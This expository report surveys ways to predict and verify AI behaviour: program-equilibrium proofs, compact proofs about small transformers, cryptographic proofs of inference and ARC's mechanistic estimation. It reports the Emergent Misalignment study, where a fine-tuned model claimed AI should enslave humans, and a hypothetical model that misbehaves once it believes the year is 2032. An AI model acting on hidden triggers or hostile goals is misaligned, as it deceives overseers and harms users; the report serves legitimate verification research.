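Defection can be harder to prove than cooperation. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, since there is no proof that such a program cooperates. But proving that FairBot defects means proving that no such proof exists, which requires assuming that the formal system is consistent. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the system can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so it can't prove that FairBot defects. An outsider who trusts the system can still predict the defection.

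FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely exploit that program. Barasz and colleagues designed a better program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent would cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for the second proof in a stronger system, which adds the consistency of the first system as an axiom. Without the stronger system, PrudentBot couldn't cooperate with a copy of itself.

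### When the search for a proof has a limit

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so it has to stop at some maximum length. This seems to threaten the argument, because the obvious way to prove that the other program will find a proof is to write out its search, and that record would be far longer than the limit allows.

Andrew Critch dealt with this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* by proving a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources. The proof of cooperation only has to include the limit, not the steps of either program's search. Raising the limit from a million characters to a billion adds just three digits, so the required proof grows much more slowly than the limit. Once the limit is large enough, the proof fits within it, and two limited FairBots cooperate.

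Nobody could wait for these programs to finish a blind search for a proof. With an alphabet of fifty symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of just 100 characters, and a real proof would be much longer. Someone who knows the theorem can predict the result in a few lines, provided they also know that the limit is large enough and that the code really follows FairBot's rule. By Rice's theorem, no method can tell, for every program, whether it follows that rule.

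### Does the proof explain the cooperation?

Barasz and colleagues gave two proofs that FairBots cooperate with each other, and they clearly thought the longer one was more illuminating. The shorter proof takes two lines because it treats both players as the same program and applies Löb's theorem to the single statement that FairBot cooperates with itself. They called this sameness "a tidy logical accident". The longer proof treats the players as two different programs to show how each one's cooperation supports the other's.

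The longer proof does well on the tests that philosophers have proposed for explanations. Suppose each program instead cooperates by default and defects only if it can prove that the other will defect. Replacing "cooperate" with "defect" throughout the argument shows that two such programs defect against each other, even though their rule sounds friendlier. The same idea thus gives a result for a new case, as Steiner required, and shows what would have happened under a different rule, as Woodward required. It also explains why the original FairBots don't both defect: they need a proof to cooperate but not to defect.

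So the proof shows what the programs will choose and also explains why, at least to someone who follows the argument about K. A reader who takes Löb's theorem on trust learns what the programs will do but may still not understand why.

It doesn't explain why anyone would want a program to behave like this, because it doesn't include the payoffs. Two FairBots would still cooperate if we changed the game so that mutual cooperation hurt both players. To explain why a programmer would enter FairBot in the original game, we have to return to the intentional stance and consider what the programmer wanted.

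### One record, several goals

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the code. Nobody writes a goal into a trained neural network in this way, so people usually infer one from what the network has done, although different goals can explain the same behavior.

A thermostat's inner state could just as well control the water level in a tank, so there is little reason to say that the state is about temperature. Fewer interpretations fit a system that has more ways of sensing and acting, and in 1981 Dennett considered rival interpretations of a human being "practically negligible".

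Ten years later Dennett took the possibility more seriously. He imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who have different accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both accounts predict her behaviour well, and each observer dismisses the occasional failure as noise. But Brown's account predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones's that she won't. Dennett argued that even her death wouldn't necessarily show that Brown's account was better overall, since Jones's might have done better on other occasions. He thought there might be no deeper fact about which account was right. Even if he was right about that, someone who has to decide whether Ella needs help can't ignore the disagreement.

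A 2025 experiment produced a similar problem in language models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and gets code with a security flaw that the answer doesn't mention. They trained another copy on the same answers, but changed the requests so that the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

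The researchers then asked both models questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the first model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The second model showed no such tendency in the main tests. Someone who had seen only the code in the training answers couldn't have told the two models apart.

The requests are a clue to the difference, but they don't determine a goal. The first model's training examples fit both a careless programmer and one who wants to harm the user. Both descriptions predict more insecure code, and their predictions differ only on other subjects. Even after the tests, neither description predicts the model's answers well, because about four in five of its answers to the selected questions weren't hostile.

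## Does understanding a network shorten the proof of what it does?

The tests that exposed GPT-4o's hostile answers covered only the questions the researchers chose to ask. To guarantee a network's behavior by brute force, we would have to try every possible input. A network that reads a list of four numbers, each from 0 to 63, has 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and a computer can run a small network on all of them in a minute or two. But each additional number multiplies the work by at least 64, and with twenty numbers there are about 10^36 possible inputs.

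Someone who understands a network may be able to prove something about all its inputs in far fewer steps than it would take to try every one. Researchers call this a compact proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for such proofs in very simple transformers. They trained 151 transformers, from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four numbers, and another 604 to do the same with 5, 10 or 20 numbers. The four-number models were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average.

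Each of their proofs has two parts: a program that computes a figure for a model's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that this figure never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The full proof is the argument plus a record of running the program on one model. The record is much longer than the argument, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of operations in the record.

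In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview with Filan, Gross described the baseline that an explanation has to beat. It takes no work to prove that a model's accuracy is at least zero. Running the model on half of the inputs proves that its accuracy is at least 50 per cent, provided it gets those inputs right. Understanding the model helps only if it gives a better guarantee for the same work.

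### Attention and copying

These transformers work in two steps. First, they score each number in the list and convert the scores into weights that add up to one, a step called attention. Then, for each of the 64 possible answers, they add up the numbers' contributions using those weights, and they output the answer with the highest total. The last number in the list also slightly affects the totals through a direct path that skips attention.

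Gross and colleagues could therefore study the two steps separately, each as a table with 64 rows and 64 columns. The attention table gives every number's score for each possible last number in the list. Its rows are nearly identical, so the last number hardly affects the scores, which rise by 1.236 on average from one number to the next. Shares of the attention grow exponentially with scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times the share of the number just below it. In the list 12, 50, 7, 31, the 50 gets more than ten billion times the share of the 31. Even in the harder list 49, 49, 49, 50, the 50 gets just over half of the total.

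The network attends to the largest number in the list and copies it. The copying table shows what each number adds to each answer. Every number above about 6 adds most to the answer equal to itself. Smaller numbers don't always do so, but only about one list in 7,000 contains nothing larger than 6. The order of the list hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the scores that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

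### What each insight saves

The first saving needs only one part of this explanation, that the right answer comes from a single number and everything else is a source of error. In the list 12, 50, 7, 31, the 12 and the 7 may each pull the result a little away from 50. If the network still answers 50 when 12 fills both places, and also when 7 fills both places, it must answer 50 for the original list, because the combined pull of 12 and 7 lies between that of two 12s and that of two 7s. So the program needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), assuming the worst order for each list.

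There are at most 64³ (262,144) such combinations, however long the lists are, but the program must also consider how often the third number appears. This "cubic" proof takes about 34 million operations, compared with 140 trillion for brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent on average.

That is about four million times less computation. Understanding which number matters accounts for a factor of roughly 64, because it leaves fewer combinations to check. The rest comes from reducing the computation in each check, mainly by computing the tables once and reusing them.

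To shorten the proof, the researchers had to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Numbers well below the largest get almost no attention, so instead of looking up what each of them contributes, the program assumes the worst contribution that any of them could make. It also finds the worst case for different parts of the network separately and adds the results, even if no single list could produce those cases together. This "sub-cubic" proof takes about two million operations, but its guarantee falls to 70.2 per cent.

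The sub-cubic proof's guarantee would have fallen further, to 34.9 per cent, without a piece of algebra called the mean+diff trick. Suppose one part of a network contributes 0 when some number y is 0 and 10 when y is 1, while another part contributes 10 when y is 0 and 0 when y is 1, give or take 1. The total is never below 9. But if we take the worst case of each part separately, we get 0 and −1, so we can guarantee only −1. If we first move the second part's average for each y into the first part, the first part is always 10 and what remains of the second is never below −1, so we can guarantee 9.

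| Proof for lists of four numbers | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, using only the main pattern of the attention table and a bound on the rest | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| The same, with a cheaper kind of bound on the rest | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

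The last column counts the values that someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour completely, if the explanation's assumptions held. Without an explanation, the count is 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies, and those that left fewer values unexplained tended to produce shorter proofs.

The proofs in the last two rows reduce computation little or not at all compared with the plain sub-cubic proof. Their methods require computation that grows more slowly with network size, but these networks are too small to benefit. All the sub-cubic proofs also have to multiply out the copying table in full, because nobody understood how the network copies 64 different numbers through an internal channel only 32 values wide.

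The same kind of proof also tended to give a tighter guarantee when the explanation fitted the model better, that is, when the model's attention table was closer to a single pattern. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in tightness between models.

The advantage of using structure is clearest for longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2^70 times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 per cent accuracy on average.

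Sampling is still the better way to estimate average accuracy alone. Testing ten thousand random lists of four numbers would typically give the average to within about 0.03 percentage points, which is much closer than a guarantee of 95.3 per cent. But the proofs cover every list, by dividing the inputs into cases and finding the worst result in each. Gross told Filan that one can therefore use the same strategy to give more weight to the cases one fears most, or to check whether any input fails, although the bounds may be much looser.

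### Small errors that a proof can't ignore

The attention table has one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest looks mostly random and seems to do nothing useful. Gross recalled that the models probably did slightly better without it. But proving something about the model requires showing that the rest does no harm, and this turned out to be the main difficulty.

The attention table is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues could replace each matrix with a simple pattern with only a small error, which they call structureless noise. To avoid multiplying the matrices out, they had to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

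A simple sum shows why the two figures differ so much. If we add up a thousand errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total will typically be about 0.3. If we know nothing about the signs, we have to allow for a total of 10, about thirty times larger. If this happens at each of three successive stages, the allowance could end up nearly 30,000 times too large.

Gross conceded to Filan that multiplying out matrices doesn't take too much computation, even in a large network. The problem gets worse when non-linear steps come between the matrices, such as the rule that replaces negative totals with zero. A small error can then decide whether a unit passes anything on, and considering every combination of such effects may take as much work as running the model on every input. The transformers in this experiment had no layers of such units, while large language models have many.

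Gross thinks researchers could retrain a network to remove noise that does nothing. They can't do this with noise from parts that do useful work elsewhere in the network. For example, a network may represent many things as directions in a space of activations. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so they interfere little, but confirming this for 10,000 directions would require comparing about 50 million pairs. Gross suggests rearranging the network so that its directions follow a system, which would let researchers calculate the overlap without checking every pair. He said he hadn't yet met a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs.

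His paper is less hopeful on this point. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. They also say that the difficulties of finding proofs are really difficulties of understanding networks. These two claims don't fit together well, because if the errors cancel for no particular reason, someone could understand everything the network does and still have no compact proof. One way to avoid this problem, which the paper suggests for future work, is to give up certainty and estimate how errors usually combine.

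### A proof strategy for larger models

Gross told Filan about a newer project based on crosscoders. A crosscoder is a second network with few layers but very many units. Researchers train it to describe the activations in all of the first network's layers as combinations of a few "features" at a time. The proof would first record which features are active for each input and calculate how accurate the model would be if the crosscoder's description were perfect. It would then bound the description's errors by passing features through the model and checking how pairs of them interact, instead of passing every input through separately.

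The computation needed for the checks would grow with the square of the number of features. With 10,000 features, the checks would take about 100 million forward passes, so they would save work only if there were more inputs than that. Finding the proof would also require running the model on every input to record its features, although Gross thought sampling could reduce that work. When he calls a proof compact, he counts only the work of checking it, not the work of studying the network beforehand. An outsider could therefore benefit from such a proof only after someone else had done far more computing.

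Gross first wanted proofs about neural networks, but came to see them mainly as a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends proofs for the same purpose, because a proof's length reflects how simple the explanation is, and the tightness of its bound reflects how accurate the explanation is.

### Rearranging five cards

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to settle a disagreement between two explanations of how a set of networks worked. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. The networks had to output that single rearrangement for each of the 14,400 ordered pairs.

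One earlier team had concluded that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Another found that each unit responds in nearly the same way to whole families of rearrangements, and proposed an algorithm based on these families. Wu and colleagues found that the networks contain sets of points that the rearrangements move onto one another, and that this structure accounts for both observations. With four cards, for example, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and with five cards, five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

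If a network uses these points exactly as the explanation describes, the score of each possible answer depends only on how that answer differs from the correct one, not on which two rearrangements the network received. An idealised network of this kind that gets one pair right therefore gets all 14,400 right, so a single forward pass is enough to check it.

Real networks differ slightly from the ideal, so Wu and colleagues' program also calculates how far a real network's scores could be from those of the idealised one. It counts a pair as proved if the correct answer's lead in the idealised network is larger than that difference. The whole check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The advantage should grow with more cards, because the computation needed grows with the square of the number of rearrangements for the proof and with the cube for brute force.

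The researchers trained 100 networks. Their program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them, but the average guarantee over all 100 was 50.4 per cent, because the program proved nothing for nearly half. The researchers found that many of the networks it failed on did not fit the explanation. In some, a quantity that should have been the same for all the relevant units varied. Others lacked some of the units that the explanation required. For the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent.

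The explanation based on families of rearrangements gave a guarantee of zero for every network. The evidence for it had come from interventions on the network's activations, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network they knew didn't work that way. A tight bound is therefore better evidence for an explanation than those interventions were. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a useless bound is weaker evidence against an explanation, since whoever turned the explanation into a program may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

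These networks contain non-linear units, so such units don't always prevent a compact proof. Wu and colleagues also describe work by Chun Hei Yip and others on modular addition. There, the non-linear units together behave like a numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. Yip's team used this to bound the model's error in linear time, so doubling the size of the problem doubles the work. In both cases, though, the task has a neat mathematical structure that most uses of language models lack.

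### Proofs that convince without explaining

The computer proof of the four-colour theorem showed that a proof can remove doubt without explaining much. Cryptographers have developed proofs that explain even less. An outsider can use one to confirm that a particular model produced a particular output, without running the model, seeing its weights or learning anything about how it works.

Many of these systems rely on the sum-check protocol, which lets someone confirm a very long sum without adding it up. Suppose a prover claims that 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. We label the four numbers with two bits, x and y, so that 3 is at (0, 0), 5 at (0, 1), 2 at (1, 0) and 7 at (1, 1). The formula f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy gives all four, and it also has values at other points. The protocol then goes as follows:

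1. The prover adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 8 + x. The checker sets x to 0 and then to 1, gets 8 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 17.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 10. Since 8 + x is now 18, the prover has to show that f(10, 0) and f(10, 1) add up to 18.
3. The prover sends f(10, y), which is 32y − 7. The checker sets y to 0 and then to 1, gets −7 and 25, and confirms that they add up to 18.
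4. The checker picks a random y, say 4, which makes 32y − 7 equal to 121. The checker then works out f(10, 4) from the original formula and gets 121 as well.

A prover who claimed that the total was 18 would have to send a different expression in the first step, such as 8 + 2x. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so unless the checker picks that point, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round, and the last step exposes it. In real systems, the checker picks from so many numbers that a false claim has practically no chance of passing.

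The protocol saves no work on a sum of four numbers, but the number of rounds grows very slowly, and a sum of a trillion terms needs only about forty. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that each entry in a product of two matrices is a sum of this kind, so the protocol suits neural networks well. For non-linear steps, the prover instead shows that every pair of input and output appears in an agreed table. The prover also publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights in advance. At the last step, the checker uses the commitment to confirm the one value that depends on the weights, without having the weights.

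Checking a proof of a network's output now takes little computation, though producing the proof still takes a lot. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM, a 2024 proof system, on a language model with 7 billion weights. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports proving all the steps of a 32-billion-weight model on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Checking that proof took 19 seconds on a single processor core. Running the model takes about 260 trillion operations, at two operations per weight for each token, so a core doing 100 billion operations a second would need more than forty minutes.

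The prover still has to do all of this work. In *NanoZK* (2026), for example, the prover runs an ordinary forward pass before it starts proving the layers. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports roughly 71 to 93 times for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, although the two comparisons use different hardware and baselines. Xia and colleagues attribute the overhead partly to the arithmetic the proofs need, which AI chips don't handle efficiently, and partly to the need to account for every intermediate value.

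The proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can change with the hardware and the order of operations. Solberg replaced it with exact whole-number arithmetic, and the two versions had the same most likely next token only 86.3 per cent of the time. Song objects to this kind of substitution and proposes checking random samples of the original computation instead, within a tolerance for rounding.

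Even a perfect proof of this kind covers only the computation that the prover carried out. An outsider who learns that a model really gave a certain answer to one prompt still can't tell what it will answer to the next. To guarantee something about all inputs, the prover would have to run the model on every one of them or have some other proof that covers them.

A prover could do that for a small network by running one of Gross and colleagues' models on all 16.8 million lists and issuing a cryptographic proof of how many answers were right. The proof would be quick to check and would give the exact accuracy, yet nobody would need to know anything about attention or copying. The link that Gross and colleagues found between short proofs and understanding therefore applies to ordinary mathematical proofs, which don't rely on probability. A cryptographic proof can be short without any understanding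 because the checker accepts a tiny risk of being fooled, which Solberg puts at about one in 10^31 for the interactive version of his proof.

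## Can a network's average output be calculated without running it?

A proof about a network must allow for the worst way small errors could combine, even if they nearly always cancel. Someone who only wants the network's average output doesn't need a proof, and usually estimates the average by running the network on a sample of inputs. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want to calculate such averages from the network's weights instead. For one simple kind of network, they can now do this more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of compute.

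### What makes an estimate mechanistic

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if we deduce it from a system's structure without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a function that turns a string of n bits into a number. A rough calculation from the function's structure suggests that its average output is 0, but running it on 100 inputs gives 1 every time. An estimate based on the sample would be 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2^n, because we know that 100 of the 2^n inputs give 1 and have no structural reason to change our estimate of 0 for the rest. For strings of 20 bits, that is about 0.0001.

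If the function returns 1 for every input, sampling gives the right answer and the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong. ARC accepts this. Its researchers believe that such a function would have a short explanation, and that an estimator should answer 1 only if someone supplies that explanation.

In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer applies the same rule to prime factors. Some numbers have an even number of them, such as 6 = 2 × 3, and others have an odd number, such as 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. We score each even case +1 and each odd case −1, and want the average score of all the numbers up to 2^30 (about 1.07 billion). Suppose we factorise 1,000 of these numbers and find 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, so the scores add up to 40. Someone who relies on sampling divides by 1,000 and gets 0.04. Winer presumes that even and odd cases are equally common,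 and that one number's score gives no information about another's. He therefore expects the scores of the remaining numbers to average zero, so he divides 40 by 2^30 and gets about 0.00000004.

Mathematicians have proved the first of Winer's assumptions but not the second, and he admits that such an estimate could be very poor if its assumptions were false. He allows the 1,000 numbers to be chosen at random, as long as we don't assume the other billion are similar. Removing the randomness doesn't make an estimate mechanistic either, as Gabriel Wu (2025) explains in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*. A program that picks its test inputs by a fixed formula gives the same answer every time, but it still generalises from those inputs without a reason.

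Winer concedes that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". He is so strict because training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs look good to people. A model might therefore behave well on every input anyone tests and badly on others.

### When can we multiply probabilities?

ARC uses a hypothetical detector to show how knowing a model's structure can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a rare probability. The detector classifies an output as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions. Suppose each condition holds for one input in a million, and we know from the model's structure that the three are independent, so we can multiply their probabilities to get 10^-18. Finding a catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10^18 runs, while ARC reckons that estimating the conditions separately takes about three million. Thirty million would be safer, because a one-in-a-million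 condition fails to appear in a million runs more than a third of the time.

The answer depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study the practice of treating two things as independent until someone points out a connection. They credit Terence Tao with stating the principle earlier. Mathematicians have long reasoned in similar ways without formal rules. Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam argued heuristically for Fermat's last theorem in 1971, more than twenty years before Andrew Wiles proved it, and others have estimated how often certain patterns appear in the Game of Life (*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, 2024).

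Gabriel Wu gives an example, due to Mark Xu, in which the presumption fails badly. In a completed Sudoku grid, every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. If we fill in the nine boxes correctly and treat the nine rows and nine columns as independent conditions, we estimate that there are about 15,000 valid grids, but the true number is about 7 × 10^21.

The estimate fails because the rows aren't independent. Three boxes side by side contain each digit three times, so if two of their rows contain every digit once, the third row must do so too. We can fix this by counting exactly the ways to fill three boxes side by side with valid rows, doing the same for columns, and assuming only that the rows as a whole are independent of the columns as a whole. This gives about 6.66 × 10^21 grids, 0.2 per cent too low. To estimate a network's output mechanistically, we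 also have to keep track of the dependencies that matter and assume independence for the rest.

### One unit by hand

Suppose a unit computes ReLU(3x + 4y), where ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose x and y are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We want to find the unit's average output.

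The total 3x + 4y also follows a bell curve. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. Half the time, the total is negative and the unit outputs 0. In the other half, the average output is 5 × √(2/π), or about 3.99. The overall average is half of that, 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

Estimating the average by sampling takes much longer. The unit's output has a variance of about 8.52, so the standard error of an average over N draws is √(8.52/N). Reducing this to 0.01 takes about 85,000 draws.

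If the total has a nonzero mean μ and standard deviation σ, a similar formula gives the average output as μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ). Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Gabriel Wu mentions the unit ReLU(x − 10), whose output is nonzero only when x is above 10. That happens about once in 10^23 draws, so nobody could use sampling to distinguish this unit from one that always outputs 0. The formula gives its tiny average directly.

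### Why a second layer needs covariances

The next layer is harder because its inputs can depend on one another. Suppose a second-layer unit subtracts the output of another first-layer unit from ReLU(3x + 4y) and applies ReLU to the difference. The table shows three choices for the other unit, all with the same average output, 1.99, and the same variance, 8.52. They give the second-layer unit very different averages.

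| Other first-layer unit | Covariance with ReLU(3x + 4y) | Variance of the difference | Second-layer average if the difference were Gaussian | True second-layer average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(3x + 4y) | 8.52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(4x − 3y) | 0 | 17.04 | 1.65 | 1.41 |
| ReLU(−3x − 4y) | −3.98 | 25 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. In the first row, one unit is a copy of the other, so the difference is always zero. In the second row, the two units are independent. In the third, only one of them is active at a time, and the difference is 3x + 4y. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so we can't work out the second layer's average without knowing the covariance.

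Once we know it, we can assume that the difference follows a bell curve and use the formula for a single unit. This gives the right answer in the first and third rows, but is about 17 per cent too high in the second. There, the difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time, which never happens with a bell curve. The approximation is better in wide networks, where each unit adds up hundreds of inputs, because the sum of many weakly related quantities roughly follows a bell curve.

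Repeating this calculation for every layer is called covariance propagation. It tracks each unit's mean and variance, and the covariance between each pair of units.

### Cumulant propagation

Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, go further by correcting for the ways activations differ from a bell curve. They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain layered networks described at the start of this report. Every layer in their networks has the same number of units, n, called the width.

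They summarise the activations in each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant of a single unit measures how lopsided its distribution is, and there are others for every pair and every group of three units. For a bell curve, all cumulants from the third order onwards are zero, so they act as a series of corrections. Cumulant propagation keeps the corrections up to some order K and works as follows:

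1. Start with the inputs, which are independent standard Gaussians. Their means are 0, their variances are 1 and all their other cumulants are 0.
2. Work out the cumulants of each unit's total from the weights. This step is exact. For a unit with weights 3 and 4, the mean is 3 times the mean of x plus 4 times the mean of y, and the variance is 9 Var(x) + 16 Var(y) + 24 Cov(x, y). Higher orders work in the same way, with products of three or more weights.
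3. Work out how ReLU changes the cumulants. To do this, replace ReLU with a Hermite expansion, which is a series of polynomials chosen to fit best where the bell curve is highest.
4. Leave out all cumulants above order K, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next layer. The means of the final layer are the estimate.

For a normally distributed total z with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the Hermite expansion of ReLU begins with roughly 1 + z/2 + z²/25. No other quadratic has a smaller mean squared error over that distribution, but this one isn't very close to ReLU at every point. When z is 0 it gives 1 instead of 0, and when z is 5 it gives 4.5 instead of 5. Polynomials are also convenient because we can calculate the average of a product of polynomials from the cumulants.

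Cutting the series short gives a good estimate of the covariance between two different units' outputs but a poor estimate of a single unit's variance. At width 256, the totals of two different units typically have a correlation of about one-sixteenth. If both totals have mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the first term of the series gives an output covariance of 0.391, and the second adds only 0.008. A unit's variance is its covariance with itself, so the correlation is 1. The first term then gives 6.25, but the true variance is 8.52.

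Wu and colleagues therefore handle such repeated units separately, by expanding both ReLU and its powers. If K is odd, they also track one number from the next order up. When K is 1, for example, they track the means and the sum of all the units' variances. Without these two changes, the error didn't shrink as the network got wider, and the method wasn't competitive with sampling.

### How the cost compares with sampling

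To estimate an average to within a typical error of ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about n² operations per layer, so the time is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the fastest version of cumulant propagation takes time of order n/ε², which is less by a factor of n. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- The weights are independent random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2/n.
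- The inputs are standard Gaussians.
- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- The activation rule is a polynomial. ReLU isn't one, although the researchers expect that the proof can be extended to it.
- The required accuracy rises with the width: ε² must shrink at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

Cumulant propagation starts from the weights of one particular network and estimates that network's own average output. This average usually isn't zero, so the problem isn't trivial even when the weights are random. Only the average over all such networks is zero, because their output weights are as likely to be negative as positive. The theorem covers the error averaged over networks, so it can't guarantee that the estimate for any one network is good.

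Even at its fastest, with K = 1, cumulant propagation takes about 4n² operations per layer, twice as many as a forward pass. With K = 2 it takes about 7n³, which at width 256 equals roughly 900 forward passes. An outsider without enough compute for a single run therefore can't use cumulant propagation either, and it wouldn't give them the output for a particular input. It replaces the thousands or millions of runs needed to estimate an average by sampling.

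### Tests at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested the method on random ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. They ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages. The best versions of cumulant propagation beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. In the best cases with four layers, they matched sampling's mean squared error with less than a hundredth of the operations, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. Sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

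With eight hidden layers, sampling did better than cumulant propagation once K reached 4. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth, but Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error of cumulant propagation grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. Their measurements roughly fit this. If K is 4, going from four hidden layers to eight multiplies the error by 16. It also nearly quadruples the computation the fast version needs, while a forward pass needs only twice as much. The advantage over sampling therefore shrinks about thirtyfold. Cumulant propagation should outperform sampling again in a wide enough network, but it does poorly in narrow ones, where tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse.

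These comparisons count operations. When the methods are compared by running time instead, cumulant propagation often did worse than sampling, though not for networks with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to their program carrying out a small share of the operations inefficiently, and they expect better software to fix it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies related methods to other random problems. It reports that they roughly match or beat sampling at estimating the number of ways to satisfy a random logical formula and the probability that every unit in a random one-layer network is active. They still do worse than sampling at estimating the permanent of a random matrix, which adds up products of entries over every way of matching rows to columns.

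Random networks aren't useful on their own, but every network has random weights before training. ARC compares the result to the first step in a proof by induction, where later steps would extend it to trained networks. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, so a method that always leaves them out will no longer work well.

### Events too rare to sample

The advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in their four-layer networks with a switch that outputs 1 if its total is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The switch's average output is the probability that the total exceeds 3. They compared cumulant propagation at K = 3 with 5,695 sampled runs, which take about the same compute.

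For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30 per cent. A sample of 5,695 runs would contain no such event about 99 times in 100, and would otherwise put the probability about a hundred times too high. Sampling therefore has a root mean squared error of ten times the probability, which is worse than guessing zero every time. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than the alternatives down to probabilities of around one in 57 million. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

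The higher cumulants contributed to this success. Wu and colleagues also tried measuring the mean and variance of the switch's total from samples and assuming a bell curve, but this method worked less well. Adding the third cumulant, also measured from samples, improved the estimate. Calculating all three through the layers instead of sampling them improved it further.

Such small probabilities matter because even very rare behaviour will occur if people query a model billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A rare event can also become common when circumstances change. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To catch it by testing, someone would have to write documents that convince the model of that date,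 and a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them. An estimator that works from the weights would only need a description of a range of possible documents, some of which might be convincing.

ARC would also like to train networks using calculated averages. In ordinary training, a disastrous but very rare output may never occur in the samples, so the network doesn't learn to avoid it. A calculated average could include that output's small contribution. Wu and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random network with sixteen. Each training step used either a calculation of the average mismatch between the two networks or 36 random inputs, which took about the same compute.

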